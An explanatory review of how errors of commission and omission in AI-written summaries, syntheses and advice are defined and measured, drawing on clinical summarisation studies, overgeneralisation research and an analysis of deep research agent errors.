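# Where AI errors cluster in summarisation, synthesis and advice, and why they are hard to check

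## What counts as an error in a summary, a synthesis or a piece of advice

People use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise documents, combine many documents into one account, and get advice. Errors in their output are harder to define than errors in arithmetic because there is no single correct answer. Two good summaries of the same report may have few sentences in common, and two good doctors may give the same patient different advice. Anyone counting errors has to decide first what the text should match, and then how much of the text a single error invalidates.

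Summarisation turns one document or record into a shorter text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe the aim as preserving the document's information in that shorter version. Synthesis combines several sources into an account that none of them contains on its own. One example is the "brief hospital course", a narrative that a doctor composes from the notes of a whole hospital stay. Hospitals call this a summary too, but it has many sources. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built an error detector for LLM-written versions of it. An advisory task starts from a person's situation, usually as that person describes it, and ends in a recommendation.

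An invented case will serve for most of the definitions. A doctor writes this note:

> Daniel Reyes, 34, twisted his ankle in a football match on Sunday. His coach thinks a worn boot may have caused the fall. Reyes is allergic to ibuprofen. He should rest the ankle for a week and come back if it still hurts.

A model condenses it:

> Daniel Reyes is 34. He twisted his left ankle at football training on Sunday. A worn boot caused the fall. He should rest the ankle for a week and come back if it still hurts.

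Two other facts are not in the note. Reyes is really 43 (the doctor swapped the digits while typing), and he did hurt his left ankle.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A text is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. "Daniel Reyes is 34" is faithful but false, because the model copied the doctor's typing error. Nothing in the note supports the word "left", so it is unfaithful, even though the guess happened to be true.

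Maynez and colleagues call this kind of addition a "factual hallucination" and defend it. They argue that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true, just as a sports report is better when its writer knows the game. They concede that researchers have reached no consensus on this. Their rule seems fine for a news digest but is a poor one for a medical record, where a reader who sees "left" cannot tell a lucky guess from an observation.

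Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, but cites other work that treats the source as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. *FaithBench* (2024) explains that some researchers use "hallucination" for text that is false about the world, and others for text that departs from its input.

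Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fix this by defining a claim as a hallucination only relative to a stated body of truth and a "conflict policy", a rule for which source takes priority when two disagree. The same "34" is correct if the doctor's note takes priority and wrong if the patient's birth certificate does.

### Errors of commission

An error of commission is output that is wrong, unsupported or inappropriate. These errors are usually divided into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which add something the source does not contain. "Training" is an intrinsic error because Reyes was playing a match, according to the note, and "left" is extrinsic because the note does not include it.

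Studies define these labels differently. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" only for fabricated information whose correct value is absent from the original note. If the note contains the correct value but the summary gets it wrong, they call the error an "inaccuracy". By their definitions, "left" is a hallucination and "training" is an inaccuracy. Liu and colleagues mark each claim true, false or unknown, and count only false claims as hallucinations. With the note as the reference, "training" is false and "left" is unknown, so only "training" is a hallucination.

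Some newer work has redefined both terms. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a scheme in which "intrinsic" covers anything the material supplied with the request does not support, and "extrinsic" covers departures from what the model should have learned in training. Under these definitions, both of Reyes's errors would be intrinsic.

Inference makes it even harder to define an error. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrase and whatever a reader could infer from the document. The scope of that exemption is a matter of judgement. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that in medical notes it should cover inferences that trained clinicians accept as valid, even when the source doesn't literally support them.

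A subtler error is to drop a qualifier. "A worn boot caused the fall" uses only words from the doctor's note, in the same order, but it is wrong because it leaves out "may have". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hardened uncertainty" and gives an example from a human clinician's note, in which "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A plan can also be recorded as a completed action. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an AI scribe, a product that drafts notes from a consultation, recorded a heart tracing as performed that day when reception had yet to arrange it.

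The boot sentence has also lost its attribution. It was the coach's opinion, but in the summary it reads as the doctor's finding. Another scribe note in the same audit made a different attribution error and listed a grandmother's cancer under the patient's mother. In text with references, the equivalent error is citing the wrong source for a claim, which *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of annotated Arabic answers, lists as "citation mismatch".

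Overstated scope means applying a claim to more people or situations than the source allows. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of an answer that widened the group of heart patients eligible for low-risk exercise by adding genotypes. An answer can also overstate the strength of a claim, as when another answer in that study raised a Class IIa recommendation, roughly "should be considered", to Class I, "is recommended".

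Information that was once correct but is now outdated counts as an error. This can happen even when the summary covers a single document. Williams and colleagues describe a summary that gave the plan from a shift handover as the final plan, although the final plan in the original note was "safe for discharge". In a synthesis of many sources, the outdated information can be a withdrawn guideline or a superseded figure, and the text may match its source perfectly.

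Faithfulness and factuality are not quite enough for judging advice. Suppose Reyes, who is allergic to ibuprofen, asks a chatbot what to take for a sprained ankle, and it recommends ibuprofen. Ibuprofen does relieve the pain of a sprain, but the advice is bad because of the allergy. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines commission in medical advice as recommending an action that is inappropriate for the particular case.

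### Errors of omission

The worst error in the Reyes summary is that it leaves out the ibuprofen allergy. An error of omission is something the output needed to include but left out, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what it needed to include. Every summary leaves something out, and Fox and colleagues accept that a concise clinical note can properly omit facts that came up in the consultation.

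So the definition has to have two parts. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, write it formally. For each sentence *u* in the source, ask whether it is important and whether the summary covers it, allowing for paraphrase. The omissions are then

{ *u* : important(*u*) = 1 and covered(*u*) = 0 }.

Coverage can mostly be assessed by comparison, but importance is a judgement, and researchers base it on different things. Bedi and colleagues use a human-written summary of the same document. Lin and colleagues define importance as the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content in a summary, which they estimate from clinicians' past summaries.

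Whether an omission counts as an error also depends on the summary's purpose. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) point out that a radiology summary must keep the site and size of findings, while an oncology discharge summary must keep the tumour stage and the treatment. They argue that without the clinical context, nobody can tell whether a model missed something or sensibly filtered it out. A pharmacist needs only the allergy from the Reyes summary, while a boot manufacturer facing a complaint needs only the coach's suspicion.

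An omission can also be partial. Fox and colleagues distinguish a fact that is missing entirely from one that is partly included or fully restated under another heading. If the summary had ended with "avoid ibuprofen", it would have included a consequence of the allergy without mentioning the allergy as the reason.

In advice, omission means leaving out an appropriate action, such as telling Reyes to get an X-ray if he cannot put weight on the foot. Wu and colleagues relate the two kinds of error to two standard measures, precision and recall. Errors of commission lower precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate. Errors of omission lower recall, the share of appropriate actions that the answer includes. Both measures matter because a chatbot that recommended nothing would make no errors of commission, and Wu and colleagues include this "do nothing" response as a comparison.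 *IatroBench* (2026), a test of health advice, also scores each answer separately for omission harm and commission harm.

Outside medicine, researchers have paid less attention to missing content. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) make "Missing Required Element" a separate category in their general catalogue of model errors, and note that earlier catalogues hardly mention it.

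### Atomic claims and units of counting

Researchers often count errors of commission by splitting a text into atomic claims, each a single factual statement. *DecMetrics* (2025) specifies that the claims should be clear, distinct and self-contained. Being self-contained partly means replacing pronouns with the names they refer to. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Einstein's work in 1905 and his Nobel Prize in 1921 becomes two claims, and the "He" in the Nobel claim becomes "Albert Einstein".

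Opinions and hedges can be lost when a summary is split into separate claims for checking. *TriQua* (2026) treats the existence of an opinion as the fact, so a sentence saying that critics found a film thrilling becomes a claim about the critics. Liu and colleagues require "X is true" and "X is likely true" to remain different claims. Otherwise, the coach's suspicion could be reduced to "a worn boot caused the fall", and the checker would mark a faithful summary wrong. Lin and colleagues keep the sentences in source notes whole, because splitting them needs another LLM call and can drop or alter clinical details.

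The Reyes summary splits into ten claims:

- Reyes is 34.
- He twisted an ankle.
- It was the left ankle.
- He was playing football.
- It was a training session.
- It was Sunday.
- A worn boot caused the fall.
- He should rest the ankle.
- The rest should last a week.
- He should come back if it still hurts.

The note supports all of these except the left ankle, the training session and the boot. Here are four error rates for this one text, counting commission only and taking the note as the authority:

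| Unit | What the rate counts | Reyes summary |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim | Claims without support in the note | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Sentence | Sentences with at least one such claim | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Whole output | Summaries with at least one such claim | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Severe case | Cases in which such a claim could seriously harm the patient | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Even the 30% depends on how the items are divided. If "playing football" is merged with "training session", and "rest" with "a week", it becomes 3 of 8, or 37.5%. The severe-case figure is even less stable. Counting the omitted ibuprofen allergy as an error raises it from 0% to 100%, because someone might well give the drug to a man with a sprained ankle.

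Omission rates are also calculated over the sentences of the source, not the summary. The summary leaves out one of the source note's four sentences, so its omission rate is 25%. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) calculate the hallucination rate over the sentences of the generated note and the omission rate over those of the consultation transcript, which is much longer. Because the denominators differ, readers can't tell which error is more frequent by comparing the two percentages.

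Whole-output rates count a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) calls this strict rule conjunctive. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported one 0, the rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, which for Reyes is 0. Averaging the sentence scores gives 0.5.

The strict rule also makes long texts look worse. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the rest, a text of *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, that is about 18% for ten claims and 87% for a hundred. (If errors bunch together in a few bad outputs, the figures are lower.)

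Studies don't share a scale for severity either. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Williams and colleagues use an eight-step scale, from no potential for harm to potential for death. Wu and colleagues measure the share of cases in which following the advice could cause severe harm. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in medical text, concludes that error rates can't be compared directly across medical question answering, clinical summaries, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Rates also vary with the scoring method.

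### What a check has to consult

A reader needs only the source document to check whether a summary is faithful to it. The doctor's note shows that "training" is wrong and that "left" has no support. To find out whether "left" is true, somebody would have to ask Reyes. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that checking added claims often takes outside knowledge. Reyes's age matches the note, so comparing the summary with the note can't show whether the age is correct. To identify omissions, a reader needs the whole source and a view of what matters in it because, as Lin and colleagues put it, there is no fixed set of claims to verify.

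Checking a synthesis requires all of its sources and a way to resolve conflicts between them. If an old hospital letter in Reyes's file contains the line "no known allergies", a synthesis that repeats it is faithful to the letter but contradicts the doctor's note, so a checker needs something like the conflict policy that Liu and colleagues describe. Comparing the synthesis with the supplied sources also won't reveal a study that the search missed. Catching that omission takes still more work, because the checker has to know the wider literature, which the person who asked for the synthesis may not know.

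Whether advice is good depends on the person's circumstances, which the request may not include. Reyes might never think to mention his allergy. It also depends on what happens afterwards, but a single outcome is a poor guide, because sprains heal after bad advice too and nobody can see how the same patient would have fared on different advice. Wu and colleagues instead had specialists rate the possible actions in each case by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. An error in their benchmark is therefore a departure from what those specialists thought appropriate, rather than an observed injury.

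## Errors in summaries of a single document

Condensing a document means selecting what to keep, compressing it, rephrasing it and connecting the pieces into running text. An LLM writes the summary word by word rather than doing these steps in order, but the steps are a useful way to sort its mistakes. In the Reyes summary, leaving out the allergy was a selection error, dropping "may have" was a compression error, and changing a match to a training session was a rephrasing error.

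### Selecting what to keep

Models leave out key facts far more often than they add unsupported ones, at least when they summarise conversations. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, including everyday chats, medical consultations, film scripts and meetings. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation, about 15 on average, and then reviewed its own list. The researchers made the final decision on the facts it rejected. They defined completeness as the share of key facts that a summary contained, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's atomic claims that the conversation supported.

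GPT-5 scored highest on both completeness (81.7%) and faithfulness (96.4%). It left out nearly one key fact in five, and about one in 28 of its claims lacked support. The older GPT-4o scored 59.6% and 96.3%, so it left out more than twice the share of key facts but made unsupported claims at almost the same rate. A leaderboard that ranks models only on factual consistency, as Vectara's does, would not show the improvement in completeness.

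Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, showed a similar split. DeepSeek-R1 kept more of the key facts than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart (71.7% against 60.1%), but was slightly less faithful (95.7% against 96.2%).

The completeness scores are probably a little harsh. The models were told only to summarise the conversation, not for whom or why, so a model that wrote a short summary lost marks even though nobody had told it to avoid brevity. The faithfulness scores are less certain, because another LLM checked the claims. On a sample that people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy at telling supported from unsupported claims was 87%, so a gap of half a percentage point between two models is weak evidence that one is more faithful.

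Older models left out more as the source got longer. GPT-4o included 74.1% of the key facts from everyday chats, which averaged about 215 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but only 36.5% of those from meetings, which averaged about 10,000. GPT-5 did almost equally well on both, at 81.8% and 80.7%. Unsupported claims, by contrast, were most common in summaries of the short chats, where GPT-5's faithfulness fell to 93.1%. This may be because friends leave a lot unsaid when they text each other, and a summary tends to state it explicitly.

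Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested models on 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. They split each novel into 4,000-token chunks and built a tree of facts for each chunk, with a theme at the root, supporting ideas on the branches and fine details on the leaves. They then gave each model the whole novel and a question about one chunk, and the model wrote a summary in reply.

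The eight models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the most trouble with the leaves. Their performance also depended on where in the book the material was. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle" because models tend to miss what is far from either end. The models did worse on questions about a passage's deeper meaning than on questions about the plot. Most of them date from 2024, and GPT-5's results on meetings suggest that newer models lose less, although a meeting transcript is a tenth as long as a novel.

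### Compressing, rephrasing and connecting

Summarising tends to remove the details that make a fact significant. In the emergency-department study by Williams and colleagues, one summary mentioned a patient's chest pain but left out that it had become constant, which was the new development. Another left out that the symptoms had improved but had still woken the patient two nights in a row. A reader of either summary would have no reason to suspect an omission.

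The same study gives little evidence that brevity causes these omissions. GPT-4 condensed notes of about 800 words to a median of 235, while GPT-3.5 used about 370. GPT-4's shorter summaries left out relevant information slightly less often (47% of summaries, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5).

When a model rephrases a document, it can swap one detail for another of the same kind. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23–25% in four models, including the small Mistral-7B, when they summarised reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. In about 45% of the hallucinations the model gave the wrong side for the blocked vessel, and in another 31% it misidentified the vessel that doctors had reopened. The paper attributes these errors to how often the reports repeat sides and vessel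 names, which makes it easy for a model to combine them wrongly. Larger models may do better, but this kind of error is easy to miss because "left" and "right" fit equally well in the sentence.

The swap can also reverse a finding. One of GPT-4's emergency summaries reported a patient's HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements in people with vertigo, as positive when it was negative. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check AI-written notes of GP consultations sentence by sentence. They classed 30% of the hallucinations they found as "negation", meaning that the note denied a clinically relevant fact.

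When a model connects facts, it adds a claim about how they are related. Of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, 10% were speculation about the cause of a condition and 17% mixed unrelated topics. An emergency summary attributed a headache to "post-surgical changes", a cause that the doctor's note hadn't given. Both the headache and the surgery may well have been real, so looking up either one in the note would not expose the error.

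Fabrication was the largest category in the consultation notes, at 43%. It doesn't come from any of the four operations, since the source contains nothing to select or rephrase. It seems to happen mostly where a document of that type usually includes information that the source lacks.

### Where errors fall in a medical summary

The clearest evidence for this comes from Williams and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write discharge summaries from the doctors' notes for 100 random visits to the University of California, San Francisco emergency department. They instructed the models not to add anything that wasn't in the notes. Two emergency-medicine residents then checked every summary. Both models were June 2023 versions, so the error rates are more than three years out of date, but where the errors occurred is still informative.

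Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's had no errors. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's, and inaccuracies in 10% and 36%, respectively.

Most of both models' hallucinations were in the plan, which covers what should happen after the visit, or in a catch-all section for other events. GPT-4's few inaccuracies were also most common in the plan. Omissions were in other sections, with GPT-4 leaving out relevant physical examination findings in 20% of summaries and parts of the history of the complaint in 10%.

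The reviewers' comments help explain the pattern. Of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations, 11 were specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, and seven were warnings about when to return to the emergency department. Discharge summaries normally include both, and when the note had none, GPT-4 often added typical ones. Many of these additions suited the patient. An instruction for Reyes to come back if his foot went numb would be sensible, but his next doctor would read it in the summary and wrongly believe that somebody had given it to him.

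Another 15 hallucinations filled in words that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy. These errors also come from filling gaps, but ordinary notes have no such gaps, so they inflate the error rate. In the most dangerous error in the study, GPT-4 completed a redacted passage with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine. When Williams and colleagues excluded the redaction errors and the invented follow-up instructions and return warnings, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

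Most of the errors were minor. A senior emergency doctor scored each for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. One was the invented stroke. In the other two, the summaries left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol and an eye pressure measurement, respectively.

Asgari and colleagues found much the same pattern in notes that a model wrote from transcripts of mock GP consultations. The plan section had the largest share of major hallucinations (21%) and the smallest share of major omissions (10%). The patient's current problems accounted for 55% of the major omissions, and past history, medication, family and social circumstances for the other 35%.

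Two studies agree on this, which makes it more believable, although both used GPT-4 from the same period. A plausible reason is that a history contains many details that a summary could omit, while a plan is short and follows a familiar form. Someone with little time to check a medical summary would do well to compare its plan with the source for additions, and to read the source's history and examination for anything the summary left out.

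### Why the two studies report such different rates

Asgari and colleagues' headline figures look far better than those from UCSF. The researchers report hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences. All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes, and the company's senior clinicians settled disagreements between the doctors who checked the notes. This calls for some caution, but most of the gap between 1.47% and 42% comes from the unit of counting.

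Errors per text give a fairer comparison of the studies. Asgari and colleagues count contradictions as hallucinations, so the UCSF figure below combines hallucinations with inaccuracies.

| | UCSF emergency summaries | GP consultation notes |
|---|---|---|
| Texts checked | 100 | 450 |
| Published hallucination rate | 42% of summaries | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Errors of commission per text | 0.58 | 0.42 |
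| Published omission rate | 47% of summaries | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Omissions per text | 0.64 | 3.8 |

By this count, the two studies found similar numbers of errors of commission. The average consultation note had 29 sentences, and if each had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The comparison is rough because one study counted individual errors and the other counted sentences.

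The consultation notes had a lower percentage of omissions than the emergency summaries, but about six times as many per text. The notes weren't necessarily worse. A transcript contains many small facts in separate sentences, and the doctors marked each relevant sentence that the note didn't cover. The doctor who wrote an emergency note had already selected what to include.

The 1.47% is also an average over 18 set-ups, some much better than others. One set-up, which first broke the transcript into a list of short facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences.

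Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations to be major, against 16.7% of the omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite hallucination rates for medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate comes from the consultation notes, so part of the range reflects differences in how researchers counted hallucinations.

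### A summary tool in hospital use

Both of those studies gave the model a single note or transcript. Hospitals have since begun using tools that summarise a patient's whole record, which is closer to synthesis. Researchers at Mount Sinai evaluated one of them, Epic IP Insights, across seven hospitals. It wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

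The researchers built an automated detector that split the summaries into small factual units and looked for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 units. That is more than ten times the number of errors per text in either of the earlier studies.

The gap is too large to accept without examining the methods behind it. A detector that checks every small unit will record more errors than doctors who read for sentences or clinically important mistakes, and a model summarising a whole record has more to get wrong. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of units in a validation set of only five summaries and 295 units. The nine disagreements alone could move the error rate by three percentage points. Yesil Science treats every flag as correct when it concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical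 facts.

On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of a patient's notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this figure doesn't show how much important information the summary left out. Measuring that would require identifying the important facts in the record and checking which ones were missing from the summary.

When the tool regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. In the other pairs, at least one version must have contained something that the other did not. The clinicians seem to have been wary of the tool. Of those surveyed, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

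### Overstated scope

A summary can overstate a finding's scope without inventing anything. Suppose a trial reports that 62% of 140 adults who wore an ankle brace walked without pain after two weeks. A summary might turn this into "ankle braces help people walk without pain", or even "people with sprained ankles should wear a brace". The first version leaves out the numbers and the participants and changes the past tense to the present, while the second turns the result into advice.

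Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They call a statement "generic" if it describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". They coded each text's conclusion as generalised if it contained a generic statement, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. They compared each summary with the abstract or article it came from.

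The odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in AI summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The odds ratio was 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while summaries by the three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals. The most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic one.

Odds ratios make such gaps look bigger than plain counts do. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number slightly more than tripled, which is still a large increase.

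Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. With that instruction, ChatGPT-4o's count for the medical abstracts rose from 65 to 80. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change that setting.

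Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

The study's main weakness is that it counts some harmless changes. Many people would naturally report a result as "the brace reduces pain" instead of "reduced pain". Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broader statement can be justified, but they did not assess whether the evidence justified each one. Their rates therefore measure how often a summary's scope differs from its source's, and the share of summaries that would mislead a reader is probably lower.

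Most of the newer models in their sample overgeneralised more than the older ones. These rates are a poor guide to later models, though, because they ran the last tests in March 2025 and the rates depended heavily on the particular model, as the spread between Claude and LLaMA shows.

Some newer evidence concerns the related problem of claims that go beyond what a trial's data support. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 registered clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers such as insurers. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to flag missing data.

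One annotator scored 51 of the resulting source-and-summary pairs on six aspects of faithfulness, each from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, which means at least 23 of the 51 received a 1. The next lowest average was 2.29, for the accuracy of numbers and other facts. The handling of statistics such as significance and confidence intervals averaged 2.73.

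Only one person annotated the summaries, so we can't tell how much of the 1.55 reflects that person's strictness about what counts as support. The ranking is more convincing than the number, because the same person scored all six aspects and the gap to the next worst is wide.

The study also checked all 1,800 summaries automatically, with a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The model's scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). Adding relevant research abstracts to the prompt raised the automatic score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because that score doesn't track unsupported claims, the gain is weak evidence that the abstracts reduced them.

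### Comparison with human writers

People also make errors when they summarise, so a model's error rate is more informative when compared with a human one. Asgari and colleagues argue that careful engineering can bring models below the human rate. They revised their prompts over successive experiments, each on 25 consultations. In one revision, they told the model to include everything the patient had denied, such as having a fever, and to write "unknown" where the transcript didn't contain the answer. After this change, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another series of experiments, where the model filled in a structured form, major omissions fell from 61 to 0.

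For the human rate, they cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The best structured-form version had three hallucinations in 25 notes, or 0.12 per note, and 2.2 omissions per note, including minor ones. On these figures, the model did better than people on both measures.

There are two reasons to discount that result. The team chose its best prompts after seeing how they performed on the same consultations used for the comparison, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The human figure also comes from other annotators, who may have applied different standards. In a fairer test, Asgari and colleagues had their own clinicians write notes and checked them in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

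Their experiments show that the set-up matters a great deal. The version that first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for an ordinary structured prompt, and nearly twice as many major omissions. One possible reason is that the extra stage gives the model a second chance to drop or distort something, and facts lost from the list can't be restored in the final note.

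Other clinical comparisons have had mixed results. *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) found that models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than medical experts. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

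Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues scored the human-written summaries that came with their conversations and found them less complete, concise and faithful than those of the weakest small model. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people blindly rank human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of pairings. They found it more informative and faithful, though they thought GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently.

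Much of the disagreement probably comes from the human summaries. Zhou and colleagues describe many of their human summaries as sparse or overly compressed because the original datasets' creators had their own conventions. The medical summaries, which experts wrote, were relatively complete. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used material such as novels, news, science articles and EU law, but no conversations or clinical notes. When they commissioned new summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human advantage grew.

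The studies also treat added information differently. Zhou and colleagues checked claims only against the conversation, while Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also checked them against outside sources. With outside sources included, human summaries scored higher on all four of their automatic methods. When they checked against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average on only one of the five datasets, news reports about scientific papers. Writers of such reports often add true background of the kind that Maynez and colleagues defend.

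## Errors in combining many sources

A synthesis can contain any error that a single-document summary can, plus some that arise only when a model combines sources. Deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations, are especially prone to errors because each step depends on the ones before it.

### Inside a research agent

In each round of its work, a research agent plans what to look for, runs a search, reads the pages it finds and makes notes, which shape its next plan. After several rounds it writes the report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, sort the mistakes in this process into four types: propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding (PING). They call all four "hallucinations", a much broader use of the word than usual. The invented example that follows contains one of each type.

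Suppose Reyes's coach asks an agent whether ankle braces prevent sprains, and tells it to use only trials in footballers. The agent plans a search for "ankle brace trials" and never limits the results to footballers. This is an intent error, because the plan doesn't match the request. An off-topic search, such as one on the history of football boots, would also be an intent error.

The search returns 40 pages, and 12 of them describe the same basketball trial, in which players who wore braces had fewer sprains. The agent writes in its notes that braces helped only players who had sprained an ankle before. None of the pages contains this claim, so it is a fabrication, which is one kind of grounding error. Another kind is misattribution, where the agent has retrieved a page that supports its claim but cites a different one. For example, it might find the correct price of a brace on a shop's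 website but cite the basketball trial.

Next, the agent searches for ways to identify players with an old sprain. This would be sensible if the note were true, but the note is false, so the step is a propagation error. One of the 40 pages the agent retrieved describes a trial in footballers, in which braces made no difference. The agent never used this page, which is a noise-induced error because it overlooked the best evidence among less relevant material.

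The finished report advises the coach to screen his players and buy braces only for those with an old injury. It reads well because everything after the incorrect note follows from it. The screening advice might be accurate. To find the mistake, the coach would have to ask why the report recommends screening.

### How common each type is

Zhan and colleagues ran six agents on 100 questions. They split each run into individual claims, planned steps and the conditions in the user's question. The claims came from both the agents' visible notes and their final reports. They then used an automated checker, which relied partly on an LLM, to look for errors.

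| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Noise score (0 to 1) | Steps off task | Conditions neglected | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
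| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Fabrication and misattribution add up to 22% or 23% for each of the first four agents. These agents differ mainly in which of the two errors they make. Most intent errors are neglected conditions, as in the example of the coach's footballers. OpenAI's agent neglected far fewer conditions than the others.

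These levels are probably much higher than ordinary questions would produce. The researchers picked 75 questions from a pool of about 320 because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and altered the other 25 so that no answer existed. The checker also makes mistakes. On existing collections of claims with known answers, it correctly judged 95.2% of claims from Wikipedia and 87.3% of scientific ones. Its error rate of about one in eight on scientific claims is large next to a measured rate of 22%, so small differences between agents mean little.

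The noise score isn't a percentage of anything. The researchers grouped the retrieved passages by topic and ranked the groups by relevance to the question. Each group that an agent ignored adds a penalty of

size × (number of less relevant groups the agent used) ÷ rank

and the score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. If the football trial is a single passage ranked first, and the agent used three less relevant groups, the penalty is 1 × 3 ÷ 1 = 3. If 12 passages had described the trial, it would be 36. So the score treats the loss of one dissenting study as minor, although that can be the most serious omission in a synthesis.

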